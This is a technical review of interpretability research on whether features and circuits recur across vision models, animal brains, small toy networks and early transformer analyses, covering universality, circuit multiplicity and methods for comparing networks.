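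The studies also disagree about classes because they divided the networks differently. Hod and colleagues grouped neurons without using the classes and found few groups that served a particular class, whereas Csordás and colleagues searched for weights that served each class and found many. If a neuron helps to detect both cats and trucks but uses different incoming weights for each, removing the neuron harms both classes, while removing one set of weights harms only one. The network would then look mixed when divided into neurons and specialised when divided into weights. Saha and colleagues found a similar contrast in recurrent networks, where two tasks that no set of neurons could separate became separable in subspaces.

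The studies also differ in how much their tasks overlap. Recognizing faces and recognizing objects require different features by the later layers, whereas recognizing cats and recognizing dogs rely on mostly the same ones. Golechha and colleagues trained their networks with a loss function that rewarded separation, so their results show what such training can produce but are not evidence of what InceptionV1 contains.

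A direct comparison would apply several of these tests to one network. InceptionV1 is a good place to start because the 5×5 branch of mixed3b contains all 30 of the layer's curve-related neurons. Researchers could lesion that branch, lesion random groups of 96 neurons from the same layer, and learn masks for classes that depend heavily on curves. If the branch is a functional module, lesioning it should harm those classes more than the random lesions do, and the masks should keep a disproportionate share of its weights.

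## Comparisons of features and circuits across image models and animal brains

InceptionV1's curve detectors would matter less if no other network had them. When Olah and colleagues proposed universality, they showed neurons that looked like curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They had also seen a couple of low-level features in InceptionV3, in networks trained on Places365 scene photographs, and in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch on ImageNet. They called this evidence anecdotal because they had not yet done much work comparing networks, and they did not know whether these low-level features were typical.

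All of these networks are convolutional and learned to label photographs, so they may share features only because they are so similar. Pictures of what neurons respond to also do not meet Olah and colleagues' standard of proof, which requires the same weights to connect the features in each network. In VGG19, for example, researchers would need to find line detectors that excite each curve detector along an arc, and opposing curve detectors that inhibit it.

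### Why correlated neurons can differ

To compare neuron $u$ in one network with neuron $v$ in another, researchers usually run the same pictures through both networks and compute the correlation between the activations:

$$r(u,v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{(u_t-\mu_u)(v_t-\mu_v)}{\sigma_u\sigma_v}$$

Here $t$ runs over every position in every picture, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's activation. A value of 1 means the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion.

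Olah and colleagues' worry about a fur detector passing for a dog detector is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that 10% of pictures contain dogs, all of them furry, and another 2% contain other furry things. A perfect dog detector and a perfect fur detector, each with an output of 1 or 0, then have a correlation of

$$\frac{0.10-0.12\times0.10}{\sqrt{0.12\times0.88\times0.10\times0.90}}\approx0.90$$

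False matches are a realistic danger with ImageNet because about a tenth of its categories are dog breeds. If the share of other furry things rises from 2% to 10%, the correlation falls to 0.67. Researchers can therefore expose a false match by changing the mix of pictures or by drawing test images with fur but no dog.

Correlation can also miss a real match. If two networks both represent dogs, but one uses a single neuron and the other spreads the feature over five, no pair of neurons will correlate strongly.

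### Neurons in repeated training runs

The easiest case for universality is one network design trained several times on the same data. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of AlexNet on ImageNet from different random starting weights. They removed AlexNet's split into two branches so that any grouping of neurons would come from training. The four copies were almost equally accurate, at 58.65% to 58.84%.

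For each neuron in one copy, they looked for the most strongly correlated neuron in the same layer of another. Some pairs were nearly perfect matches, with correlations close to 1, while the worst pairs in the first layer had correlations of about 0.3. The share of neurons with no match above 0.5 was as follows:

| Convolutional layer | Neurons without a match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
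| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

Curve detectors could still recur across networks, since a minority of neurons in the middle layers had a match. But these results rule out the strongest form of neuron-level universality, in which retraining a network would produce the same neurons in a different order. A correlation of 0.5 is also a lenient threshold, so some matched pairs may detect different things.

Li and colleagues then tested whether unmatched neurons were unique to one copy. They predicted each neuron in one copy from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty that kept most of the weights at zero. A good prediction used an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. This suggests that the two copies often represent the same small set of features but divide it among neurons differently. For instance, one copy might use six neurons for faces and the other five,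 leaving one neuron unmatched.

The predictions were poor in the third to fifth layers even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues did not fully understand why. The deeper features may differ between training runs, or the method may have failed to find a mapping that exists.

### Neurons shared by different kinds of model

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compares eight models that differ far more than four copies of AlexNet do. Three are generators, which produce pictures from random numbers. The other five take pictures as input, and include residual networks and vision transformers. One of these learned from labels, one from captions, and three from unlabelled pictures. The search for shared neurons had four steps:

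1. Have a generator draw 1,600 pictures, and record its activations while it does so.
2. Run the pictures through another model and correlate every neuron in the generator with every neuron in that model, whichever layers they are in.
3. Keep a pair only if each neuron is among the other's five closest matches.
4. Repeat this for the other models, keep the generator neurons that have a partner in all of them, and merge those that do the same thing.

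About 50 concepts typically remained. For pictures of a tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera, the concepts included the fish, a person's head, hands and shirt, and less obvious properties such as contours and shading. Unlike earlier methods based on labelled image regions, this one did not require the researchers to name any concept in advance.

Because the activations have to agree position by position, a neuron for heads can't match a neuron for shirts merely because both appear in the same pictures. But a neuron for fur could still match a neuron for dogs if fur and dog occupy nearly the same positions. This is the case in one of the published sets of concepts, which comes from pictures of a single breed, the briard, that has long hair all over. The method also sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons can be each other's best match without being very alike.

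The generators allow a partial check on what the matched neurons represent. The researchers adjusted a generator's random input until one of its matched neurons reproduced a target pattern of activation, which let them see what that neuron contributed to a picture. In one case, a neuron that might have seemed to represent hats turned out to represent the colour red. This check identifies only what the generator's neuron represents, and its partner in the other model could still respond to something else.

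Fifty concepts are few compared with the thousands of neurons in each model. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, asked how the number of shared neurons changes as models grow. They matched image generators with other vision transformers of similar size, from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters, using 50,000 generated pictures. This time they kept only pairs in which each neuron was the other's single closest match. The number of shared neurons followed a power law:

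$$R=c\,x^{\alpha}$$

Here $x$ is the average number of neurons in the two models, $c$ is a constant, and $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With $\alpha=0.6$, two models with ten times as many neurons share about four times as many, so the shared fraction falls by about 60%.

Untrained networks produced very few matches, and the number did not rise systematically with size, which is good evidence that training creates the shared neurons. The shared neurons also became more selective in larger models, while the rest still responded to a mixture of things. Dravid and colleagues explain both trends with superposition. In their account, the most useful features get their own neurons, which makes them easy to match, while other features are mixed together in ways that differ from one network to the next. If so, larger models could have just as much in common as smaller ones, even though a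 smaller fraction of their individual neurons match.

### One dictionary for three models

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for shared features that no single neuron represents. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one dictionary of 6,144 features on the final layers of three vision transformers. ViT learned from labels, SigLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and DinoV2 learned from pictures alone.

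Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three use the same list of features. At each training step, the program picks one model $i$ at random and encodes its activations as a list of feature strengths $Z^{(i)}$. It then uses that list to rebuild the activations $A^{(j)}$ of every model $j$, and minimises the total error:

$$\sum_{j}\big\lVert A^{(j)}-Z^{(i)}D^{(j)}\big\rVert$$

where $D^{(j)}$ contains the directions of the features in model $j$. A feature found in DinoV2 therefore reduces the error more if it also helps to describe what SigLIP and ViT are doing.

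The dictionary could partly reconstruct each model's activations from those of another, so the models share information. To see whether they also share individual features, Thasarathan and colleagues measured how evenly each feature's activity was divided among the three models, on a scale from 0 (one model only) to 1 (equal shares). More than 1,000 features were at the top of the scale, and there was another peak at about 0.6. A feature used equally by two models and never by the third would score $\log 2/\log 3$, or 0.63, so the features around this second peak are probably mostly shared by two models.

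A feature could fire equally often in all three models but on different pictures, so Thasarathan and colleagues also counted how often a feature fired in all three at the same place in the same picture. For roughly the 100 most important features, 50% to 80% of a model's activations coincided with activations in the other two. Over the 1,000 most important, the average was 34% for SigLIP, 33% for ViT and 27% for DinoV2. Agreement on particular pictures was often limited, even among features that the training procedure pushed the models to share.

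Joint training could also have created some of the apparent overlap. Thasarathan and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder on each model separately and compared the resulting dictionaries with the shared features. Of the shared features, 38% had a match (cosine similarity above 0.5) in ViT's own dictionary, 26% in DinoV2's and 23% in SigLIP's, compared with none for random directions. They took the unmatched features as a sign that joint training finds shared features that separate training misses, but some could equally be compromises that suit three models at once and describe none of them well. The evidence is best for the features that fired together most often, because they were more likely to have a match.

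The method can also show where models differ. The researchers optimised a picture for each model to activate the same curve feature, and DinoV2's picture contained larger curves. Some features fired only in DinoV2, such as those for lines that converge towards a vanishing point and for scenes tilted to the left or right. DinoV2 is trained to give similar descriptions of different views of a picture, which may explain why it has more features for geometry.

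### Object dimensions in 162 models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) made the largest of these comparisons in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, which covers 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers and 12 models of other designs. They argued that individual neurons are too fine-grained to match across so many models, so they compared which objects each model represents as similar.

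They used 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they took the activations $z$ in the second-to-last layer and computed the similarity of every pair of pictures:

$$S_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Two pictures with identical activations have a similarity of 1, and two with very different activations have a similarity near 0. The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with the distance between activations. The table of similarities is approximated as $S\approx WW^{\top}$, where $W$ gives each picture 50 non-negative numbers. Each of the 50 columns of $W$ is called a "dimension". For example, one dimension might have high values for all the animals and low values for everything else.

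The 162 models gave 8,100 dimensions. For each pair of models, a program matched the dimensions one to one and scored each match by the squared cosine between the two columns. A dimension's universality is its average score over the other 161 models, adjusted so that 0 means no better than chance. Universality ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of the same model typically matched each other with a score of 0.84, so the most universal dimension reached 64% of the realistic maximum.

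An average squared cosine of 0.54 could come from close matches in about half the models or from loose matches in nearly all of them. In a hypothetical loose match, one model's dimension has equal values for dogs and cats, and another's has values only for dogs. With equal numbers of dog and cat pictures, their squared cosine is 0.5.

To find out what the dimensions represent, Mahner and colleagues showed people the 64 pictures with the highest values for each of 1,059 representative dimensions. The participants said whether the pictures shared an object or idea, a visual appearance, both or neither. They answered "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal. For 80% of the most universal dimensions, they said the pictures shared an object or idea, with or without a similar appearance. At three earlier depths in the networks, universal dimensions were also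 more interpretable, although fewer of them concerned objects.

This is encouraging for the circuits programme, because the dimensions that models share are also the ones people can understand. But those dimensions leave out much of what each model does. The less universal dimensions mattered just as much to a model's similarity table, with a correlation of only 0.08 between universality and importance in the typical model. Thasarathan and colleagues, by contrast, reported that their most important features were also the most widely shared, with a correlation of 0.63 between a feature's importance and the number of times it fired in all three models. Part of that correlation comes from how the two quantities are measured, because a feature that fires often has more chances to fire in all three models at once and also has a higher average activation, which counts towards its importance.

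### Whether architecture or training matters

Mahner and colleagues compared 64 models trained on the same ImageNet task and found no significant effect of architecture on universality. They estimated that architecture explained 7% of the variation between models, but the 95% confidence interval extended from below zero to 29%, so the data are consistent with either no effect or a fairly large one. The p-value was 0.33 after correction for multiple tests and would be about 0.07 without the correction.

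The type of training task did matter in one comparison of 23 ResNet-50 networks that had learned different tasks from the same pictures, where it explained about 60% of the variation in universality. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes scored highest, and those trained on tasks like removing noise scored lowest. All of them scored well below the typical model, with group averages of 0.05 to 0.12 compared with a median of 0.22. Mahner and colleagues concluded that no single design choice accounts for universality. That is a fair summary of the whole set of models, but a narrow enough task evidently produces unusual features.

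Training an image model on captions instead of a fixed list of categories can produce different kinds of features. In 2021 Goh and colleagues, who included several members of the circuits group, described "multimodal neurons" in a version of the caption-trained model CLIP based on a residual network. The best-known responds to photographs of spiders, to the comic-book hero Spider-Man, and to a picture of the written word "spider". These have little in common visually, so this neuron goes beyond the object detectors described in InceptionV1. Thasarathan and colleagues found features in SigLIP, which also learned from captions, that respond both to an object and to text about it. Such features may recur among models trained on captions without being universal among image models.

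### Curves and wiring in vision transformers

Vision transformers are a harder test of the original claims because they connect patches of an image through attention instead of sliding filters over it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* examines three vision transformers, one trained with labels, one with captions and one with neither. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer and labelled about 6,600 of the resulting features by hand. In a blind test, the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the features easier to interpret than individual neurons.

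As in convolutional networks, early layers contained mostly colours and lines, and later layers contained more object parts and whole objects. The second layer of the model trained on labels had curve detectors. The researchers drew curves at every angle and measured the response, one of the tests the circuits group had used on InceptionV1. Each feature responded to a particular range of angles, and together the features covered the full circle. This test answers the objection about correlated features better than any of the large comparisons, because the drawings contain only the curve, without the things that usually accompany curves in photographs, but it covers only one family of features in one model.

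There were also differences. One first-layer detector for L-shaped corners worked only when the corner was well aligned with the grid of patches, and failed when it was split between patches. A convolutional filter doesn't have this problem because it uses the same weights at every position. Other features responded to a particular row, column or patch of the picture, whatever it contained. Similar features in two architectures may therefore not be reliable in the same places.

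To study wiring, the researchers built a "residual replacement model", a simplified version of the network in which the autoencoder features stand in for the residual stream. The importance of a connection from feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ is approximately

$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u')$$

where $m$ is the score for the predicted class and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset. The second factor is how much $u$ changes $d$, and the first is how much $d$ changes the score. Working backwards from the last layer, a program keeps the features with the most important connections to those it has already chosen.

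Averaged over a range of circuit sizes, these circuits reproduced 94% of the class score in the model trained on labels, 85% in DINOv2 and 82% in CLIP. Circuits made of neurons reproduced only 61%, 43% and 32%, respectively. When the researchers removed the circuit's features in earlier layers, those in later layers lost about 54% of their activation on average, so a substantial part of that activation came from elsewhere.

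The connections in these circuits can't be compared directly with the grids of weights in InceptionV1. Each connection summarises everything that happens between two layers, including attention, and the method averages each feature over all image positions. So a connection can show that line detectors contribute to a curve detector, but not that the lines must form an arc. Vi-CD, the patching method for vision transformers, doesn't test spatial arrangement either.

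The other large comparisons use only activations, so none of them tests whether the same weights recur. The closest evidence comes from early layers. The circuits group found similar components in the weights of high-low frequency detectors in other networks, and Voss and colleagues saw colour and black-and-white neurons separate in several networks. Neither finding came with figures for how closely the weights agreed. There is no comparable evidence for circuits like the one for dog heads.

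### Monkey and mouse brains

Animal brains differ from image classifiers more than any two artificial networks differ from each other, so features shared by both would be especially good evidence that they reflect the structure of the visual world. Mahner and colleagues compared their 162 models with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, of two macaques. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted both the recordings (correlation 0.74) and which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (correlation 0.76).

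Models trained on narrow tasks may score poorly on both measures, which would raise these correlations. A comparison within each model avoids that problem. The more universal half of a model's dimensions predicted people's choices 42% of the time and the less universal half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The difference was consistent but small. Eight of nine models also became more universal after extra training to make their similarity judgements more like people's.

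These results concern broad similarities between objects, whereas Olah and colleagues had hoped for evidence about specific features. They wrote that if researchers discovered a previously unknown feature in an artificial network and neuroscientists then found it in a brain, that would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

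In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) describe cells in mice that resemble these detectors. They showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images. Overnight, they trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response. They used the network to create 20 pictures for each neuron that differed from one another as much as possible but should all produce at least 85% of its strongest response. The next day they showed these pictures to the same mice. The neurons responded at about 75% of the level for their best single picture, reasonably close to the prediction.

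For many neurons, the 20 pictures varied in one part of the neuron's field of view and stayed the same in the other. The variable part could contain any piece of a particular texture, but the fixed part had to contain a specific pattern. Ding and colleagues tested this description by building new pictures to match it. These produced 86% of the response to the original set, while pictures made entirely of texture produced only 31%.

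In about three quarters of the neurons, the variable part preferred finer detail than the fixed part. The researchers also gave their network pictures of bird outlines filled with stripes, set against different stripes. For 99% of the simulated neurons, the picture that drew the strongest response contained a boundary between bird and background. The stripes on the two sides differed only in fineness for 39% of neurons, only in direction for 22%, and in both for 38%.

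The mouse result is strikingly similar to high-low frequency detectors, but it is not quite the confirmed prediction that Olah and colleagues had in mind. Ding and colleagues describe their approach as data-driven, and their search didn't specify what kind of detector to look for, so they could not have found the two-part structure merely by choosing test pictures that contained it. The two lines of work were not entirely separate, because Sophia Sanborn, one of the researchers on the mouse study, had earlier discussed connections between circuits and neuroscience with Olah's group.

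The mouse neurons also differ from the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, which respond to coarse and fine areas largely regardless of their exact pattern. The mouse neurons respond to a particular pattern on the fixed side, and some respond best to a change in stripe direction with no difference in frequency. The results with striped birds also come from the network that imitates the mouse neurons, not from the mice.

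Ding and colleagues examined some of the wiring, using a dataset that combines recordings from a mouse with a map of the connections between its neurons. Neurons that tolerated more variation tended to receive input from neurons that tolerated less. To show a closer match to InceptionV1, researchers would need to trace the inputs of individual two-part cells in the mouse and find separate inputs for fine and coarse detail.

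## Small networks whose solutions can be checked exactly

Researchers can't list every circuit in InceptionV1 that might detect cars, so they don't know whether the published one is the only one. In a network with only a few neurons, a program can try every possible circuit. For some mathematical tasks, researchers can also work out in advance many of the solutions a network might learn. They have used small networks like these to test whether training always leads to the same circuit and whether a circuit has only one correct description.

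### One family of solutions, different members

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) splits the universality claim into two versions. Strong universality means that all networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. Weak universality means that they follow the same principles, but each network's particular features and circuits are somewhat arbitrary.

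They trained small networks to combine the members of a group. A group is a set of reversible operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single operation in the set. For example, the turns of a clock hand by whole numbers of hours form a group. A turn of 10 hours followed by a turn of 3 leaves the hand where a turn of 1 hour would.

A representation replaces each operation with a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. On the clock, a turn of $a$ hours can become a rotation by $30ka$ degrees, where $k$ is a whole number. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks store the matrices for the two inputs $a$ and $b$, multiply them, and score each possible answer $c$ by how well it matches the product. On the clock, the score is proportional to

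$$\cos\big(30^\circ\times k\,(a+b-c)\big)$$

For 10 + 3 with $k=1$, the answer 1 scores 1 and the answer 2 scores 0.87. With $k=2$, the answers 1 and 7 both score 1, so a network that uses this representation also needs another to break the tie. Each basic representation has its own circuit, so listing the representations also lists the possible circuits.

Chughtai and colleagues tested seven groups, with two architectures and four training runs of each. They concluded that every network used this algorithm, but that the representations varied. They then trained 50 networks on the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, changing only the random seed. The networks most often learned two representations, but some learned more, and which ones they learned varied. The researchers took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

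The choice of representation wasn't completely arbitrary. The networks learned one representation with 4×4 matrices much more often than another with matrices of the same size, which puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) later gave a likely reason: a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common representation and at least 100 for the rarer one.

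### A dispute about the algorithm

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues examined networks of the same design, trained on the same task, but reached a different conclusion about the algorithm. They found that each neuron tracked a simpler property, such as whether the combined rearrangement puts object 1 in position 5. Twenty-five such neurons, one for each pairing of an object with a position, are enough to identify any rearrangement of five objects. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the simplest representation, where each matrix is a single number. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account equally well.

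Both groups had supported their accounts with ablations. Wu and colleagues found that both had described individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the proposed algorithm, and the effects were in the same direction as in the original experiments. The results of an intervention can therefore be consistent with a wrong explanation.

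As a stricter test, Wu and colleagues turned each explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. If an explanation leaves out something important, the program must use the worst case for that part, which weakens the guarantee. Programs based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, while those based on Stander and colleagues' explanation guaranteed nothing for any of them. A weak guarantee doesn't prove an explanation wrong, because the program's calculation may be too conservative. However, Wu and colleagues claimed to understand only about half of their networks, so the conclusion that every network uses one algorithm is less certain than it first appeared.

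### Two ways to add on a clock

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found two algorithms in networks that add numbers on a clock. Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers around a circle. For example, on a clock face, 10 is 300 degrees clockwise from 12, and 3 is at 90 degrees.

The Clock algorithm adds the angles. The total is 390 degrees, the same position as 30 degrees, so the answer is 1. This is the matrix method that Chughtai and colleagues describe, applied to a clock.

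The Pizza algorithm instead finds the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. For 10 and 3, this point is at 15 degrees from the centre. Doubling this angle gives 30 degrees, so the answer is again 1. For 4 and 9, the halfway point is on the opposite side of the centre, at 195 degrees. Doubling gives 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, so the answer is also 1. All pairs with the same sum have halfway points on a single line through the centre, and the region around each line looks like two opposite slices of pizza.

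The halfway point is hard to read when it is close to the centre. In the Pizza algorithm, the score for each answer is the Clock score multiplied by $|\cos(15^\circ\times(a-b))|$, which is the distance of the halfway point from the centre. The right answers therefore receive these scores:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

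The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their halfway point is the centre. The halfway point of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so a network can't use it to tell the two sums apart. A network can get around this by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues studied networks that added numbers on a clock with 59 hours. When they restricted a Pizza network to one of its circles, it was right 32.8% of the time, and with three circles it was right 91.4% of the time.

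The design of the network influenced which algorithm it learned. The Clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two numbers, which attention makes possible. The Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU because $|x|=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$. As Zhong and colleagues increased the strength of attention, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch.

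Clock and Pizza networks have the same circular features but use them differently, so a researcher who looked only for those features would wrongly conclude that the networks share a circuit. The same mistake is possible when comparing image models.

Many networks used neither algorithm. By a strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of the networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left most of these unexplained, even though they knew the correct answer to every addition problem.

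*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) disputes how different Clock and Pizza are, describing both as approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, suppose a number from 0 to 11 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 4. The first remainder allows 1, 4, 7 and 10, and the second allows 2, 6 and 10, so the number is 10. In both kinds of network, each cluster of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the clusters together single out one. The networks can therefore share an algorithm at this level of description even though their detailed calculations differ, but those details still matter for predicting the effect of editing a weight.

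### Counting the explanations of one network

A single trained network can also have several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then searched for explanations in two ways.

One search started with circuits. It tested every possible set of neurons and connections with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. It then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit with a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that matched the neuron's activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid sets of labels, for a total of more than 45,000.

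One circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if any output above 0.25 counts as "on", and AND if only outputs above 0.75 count. Either label can be valid if the labels of later neurons are consistent with it.

In the other search, Méloux and colleagues started with two logical formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that carried out their intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced the chosen neurons' activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. Both formulas passed every such test, and the team found 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons.

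As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one explanation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions.

These totals overstate how many substantially different explanations there are. The search didn't require circuits to be as small as possible, so it counted two circuits separately even if they differed by only one unnecessary connection. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so a circuit can pass the test without matching the network in much detail. But Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

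They also tried a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which were only three neurons wide, contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. The problem therefore persisted with more complicated inputs, although the part the program could search was still tiny.

### Replies to the result

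Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation may be useful without being unique, as long as it predicts what the network will do or lets someone control it. This standard is reasonable for removing the circuit that makes CLIP misread pictures, where success means fewer errors. It is not enough to support the claim that InceptionV1 recognises cars by combining windows and wheels, because another circuit that explains the same behaviour might work differently.

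Another reply is to set a stricter standard for explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and testing it in several independent ways. The curve circuit meets this standard better than most circuits do, since researchers tested it in several ways and rebuilt it by hand.

Some of the rival circuits may describe the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a result by Heimersheim and Nanda on two common tests, one that corrupts parts of a working network and one that restores parts of a corrupted network. If a circuit needs all of its parts, corrupting any one of them breaks it, so the first test finds them all, while the second finds only the output. If any one part is enough, the second test finds them all and the first finds only the output. Two researchers using different tests could therefore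 report different circuits but agree about how the network works.

Later studies examined how serious the problem is in practice. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pre-trained language models. It confirmed that more than one subset can be sufficient, but alternatives were less common when the model was confident in its answer. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts that explanations need not be unique, but reports that the circuits it compared were not functionally interchangeable. This suggests that further tests could rule out some of the competing circuits, even if the usual tests cannot.

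### From toy tasks to natural images

Results from small networks are relevant to image models mainly as counterexamples. They show that similar training can produce different circuits, and that more than one circuit can pass the usual tests. There is no obvious reason why either problem would disappear in a larger network.

How often these problems occur is much less likely to carry over. On a clock with a prime number of hours, such as 59, many circular arrangements work equally well, so which one a network learns can depend on chance. In photographs, some features are much more useful than others, which may be why edge and curve detectors keep reappearing. An image classifier also has to separate many categories at once, which could reduce the number of valid explanations, as extra functions did in Méloux and colleagues' experiments. But it also has far more neurons, and larger networks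 had more explanations in those experiments. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger in a network like InceptionV1.

In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) studied 50 trained copies of flyvis, a model of the fly's visual system with 64 types of cell whose connections follow a map of the fly's wiring. Training adjusted 734 parameters so that the network, together with a small decoder, could estimate motion in scenes from an animated film. Flyvis is an intermediate case because it is too large for anyone to list all its circuits, but Dhawan could test each of its 604 kinds of connection separately.

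In flies, cells called T4 and T5 respond to motion in particular directions. Dhawan silenced their output in each copy of the network and checked whether the copy still handled eight test clips as before. Forty copies handled at most two of the clips as before, but two copies still handled six that way. Part of the damage may have come from the decoder losing 8 of its 34 inputs.

Dhawan also searched for small sets of other cell types that would let T4 and T5 keep their preferred directions. The search succeeded in 25 of the 50 copies. One cell type, Mi1, was in all 25 sets, but the other members varied. The search added one cell type at a time and stopped after 15, so it may have missed working sets in the other copies. The successes are also uncertain, because the test didn't account for how strongly the cells responded. When Dhawan checked response strength for six of the sets, only two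 still passed.

The importance of a connection also depended on what replaced its signal. Dhawan estimated the effect of setting each connection to zero and measured the effect of replacing its signal with an average from other clips. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.13. Estimates designed for replacement with the average had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured effects. A claim that a connection matters is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what replaced the signal.

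## Evidence from language models

Flyvis and InceptionV1 both take images as input, so they could share a feature such as an edge detector. A language model takes text, which has no edges or curves, so the curve feature and its wiring cannot literally recur there. The method of reading weights and some of the abstract patterns could still carry over, and features and wiring might also recur across language models.

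### What changes between pictures and text

Rotating an image slightly produces a slightly different curve, which matches the next curve detector in the family. A language model, however, receives text as a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000, and one token cannot be gradually changed into another.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) describes "alphabet neurons", which may be the closest known parallel to the curve detectors. Each responds most strongly to a single letter and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. For 18 of the 26 letters, the researchers found such neurons in several separately trained copies of GPT-2. These neurons cover the alphabet somewhat as the curve detectors cover the angles, but no rule like rotation turns the weights for A into the weights for B.

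Position also matters differently in text than in images. The parts of a small curve lie close together, so a 5×5 grid of weights can cover them. In text, the relevant word may be three tokens back in one sentence and three hundred in another, and a grid with a fixed weight for each relative position can't adapt to that. Attention heads can, because where they take information from depends on what the tokens are.

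The residual stream also allows connections between any two layers, however far apart, because whatever a layer adds to this running sum stays there unless a later layer removes it. Multiplying the output weights of the earlier layer by the input weights of the later one gives the strength of the connection. Elhage and colleagues call these products "virtual weights".

### Reading the weights of a transformer

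In their 2021 work, Elhage and colleagues wrote that the circuits approach had to be "significantly rethought" for language models. They started with toy transformers that had at most two layers of attention and no MLP layers. Let $x_j$ be the list of numbers in the stream at token $j$. An attention head then adds the following to the stream at token $i$:

$$h_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\underset{j\le i}{\text{softmax}}\big(x_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_j\big)$$

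The matrix $W_{QK}$ determines how much token $i$ attends to each earlier token $j$, as shares $A_{ij}$ that add up to 1. The matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies from those tokens. Because the two matrices are separate, researchers can study where a head attends separately from what it copies.

In a model with one layer, $x_j$ depends only on the token at position $j$, through a table $W_E$ that gives each token its starting numbers. Another table, $W_U$, turns the final stream into a score for every possible next token. Multiplying everything out leaves two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

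$$W_E^{\top}W_{QK}W_E\qquad\text{and}\qquad W_UW_{OV}W_E$$

In a transformer attention head, the query-key (QK) circuit determines how strongly any token attends to another. The output-value (OV) circuit determines how attending to a token changes the score of every possible next token.

The circuits group had also multiplied weights together in InceptionV1, but had to ignore the ReLU between them. In an attention-only model, the only thing between the weight matrices is a rescaling step, which Elhage and colleagues ignore, so the multiplied weights are exact once one knows where the head attends.

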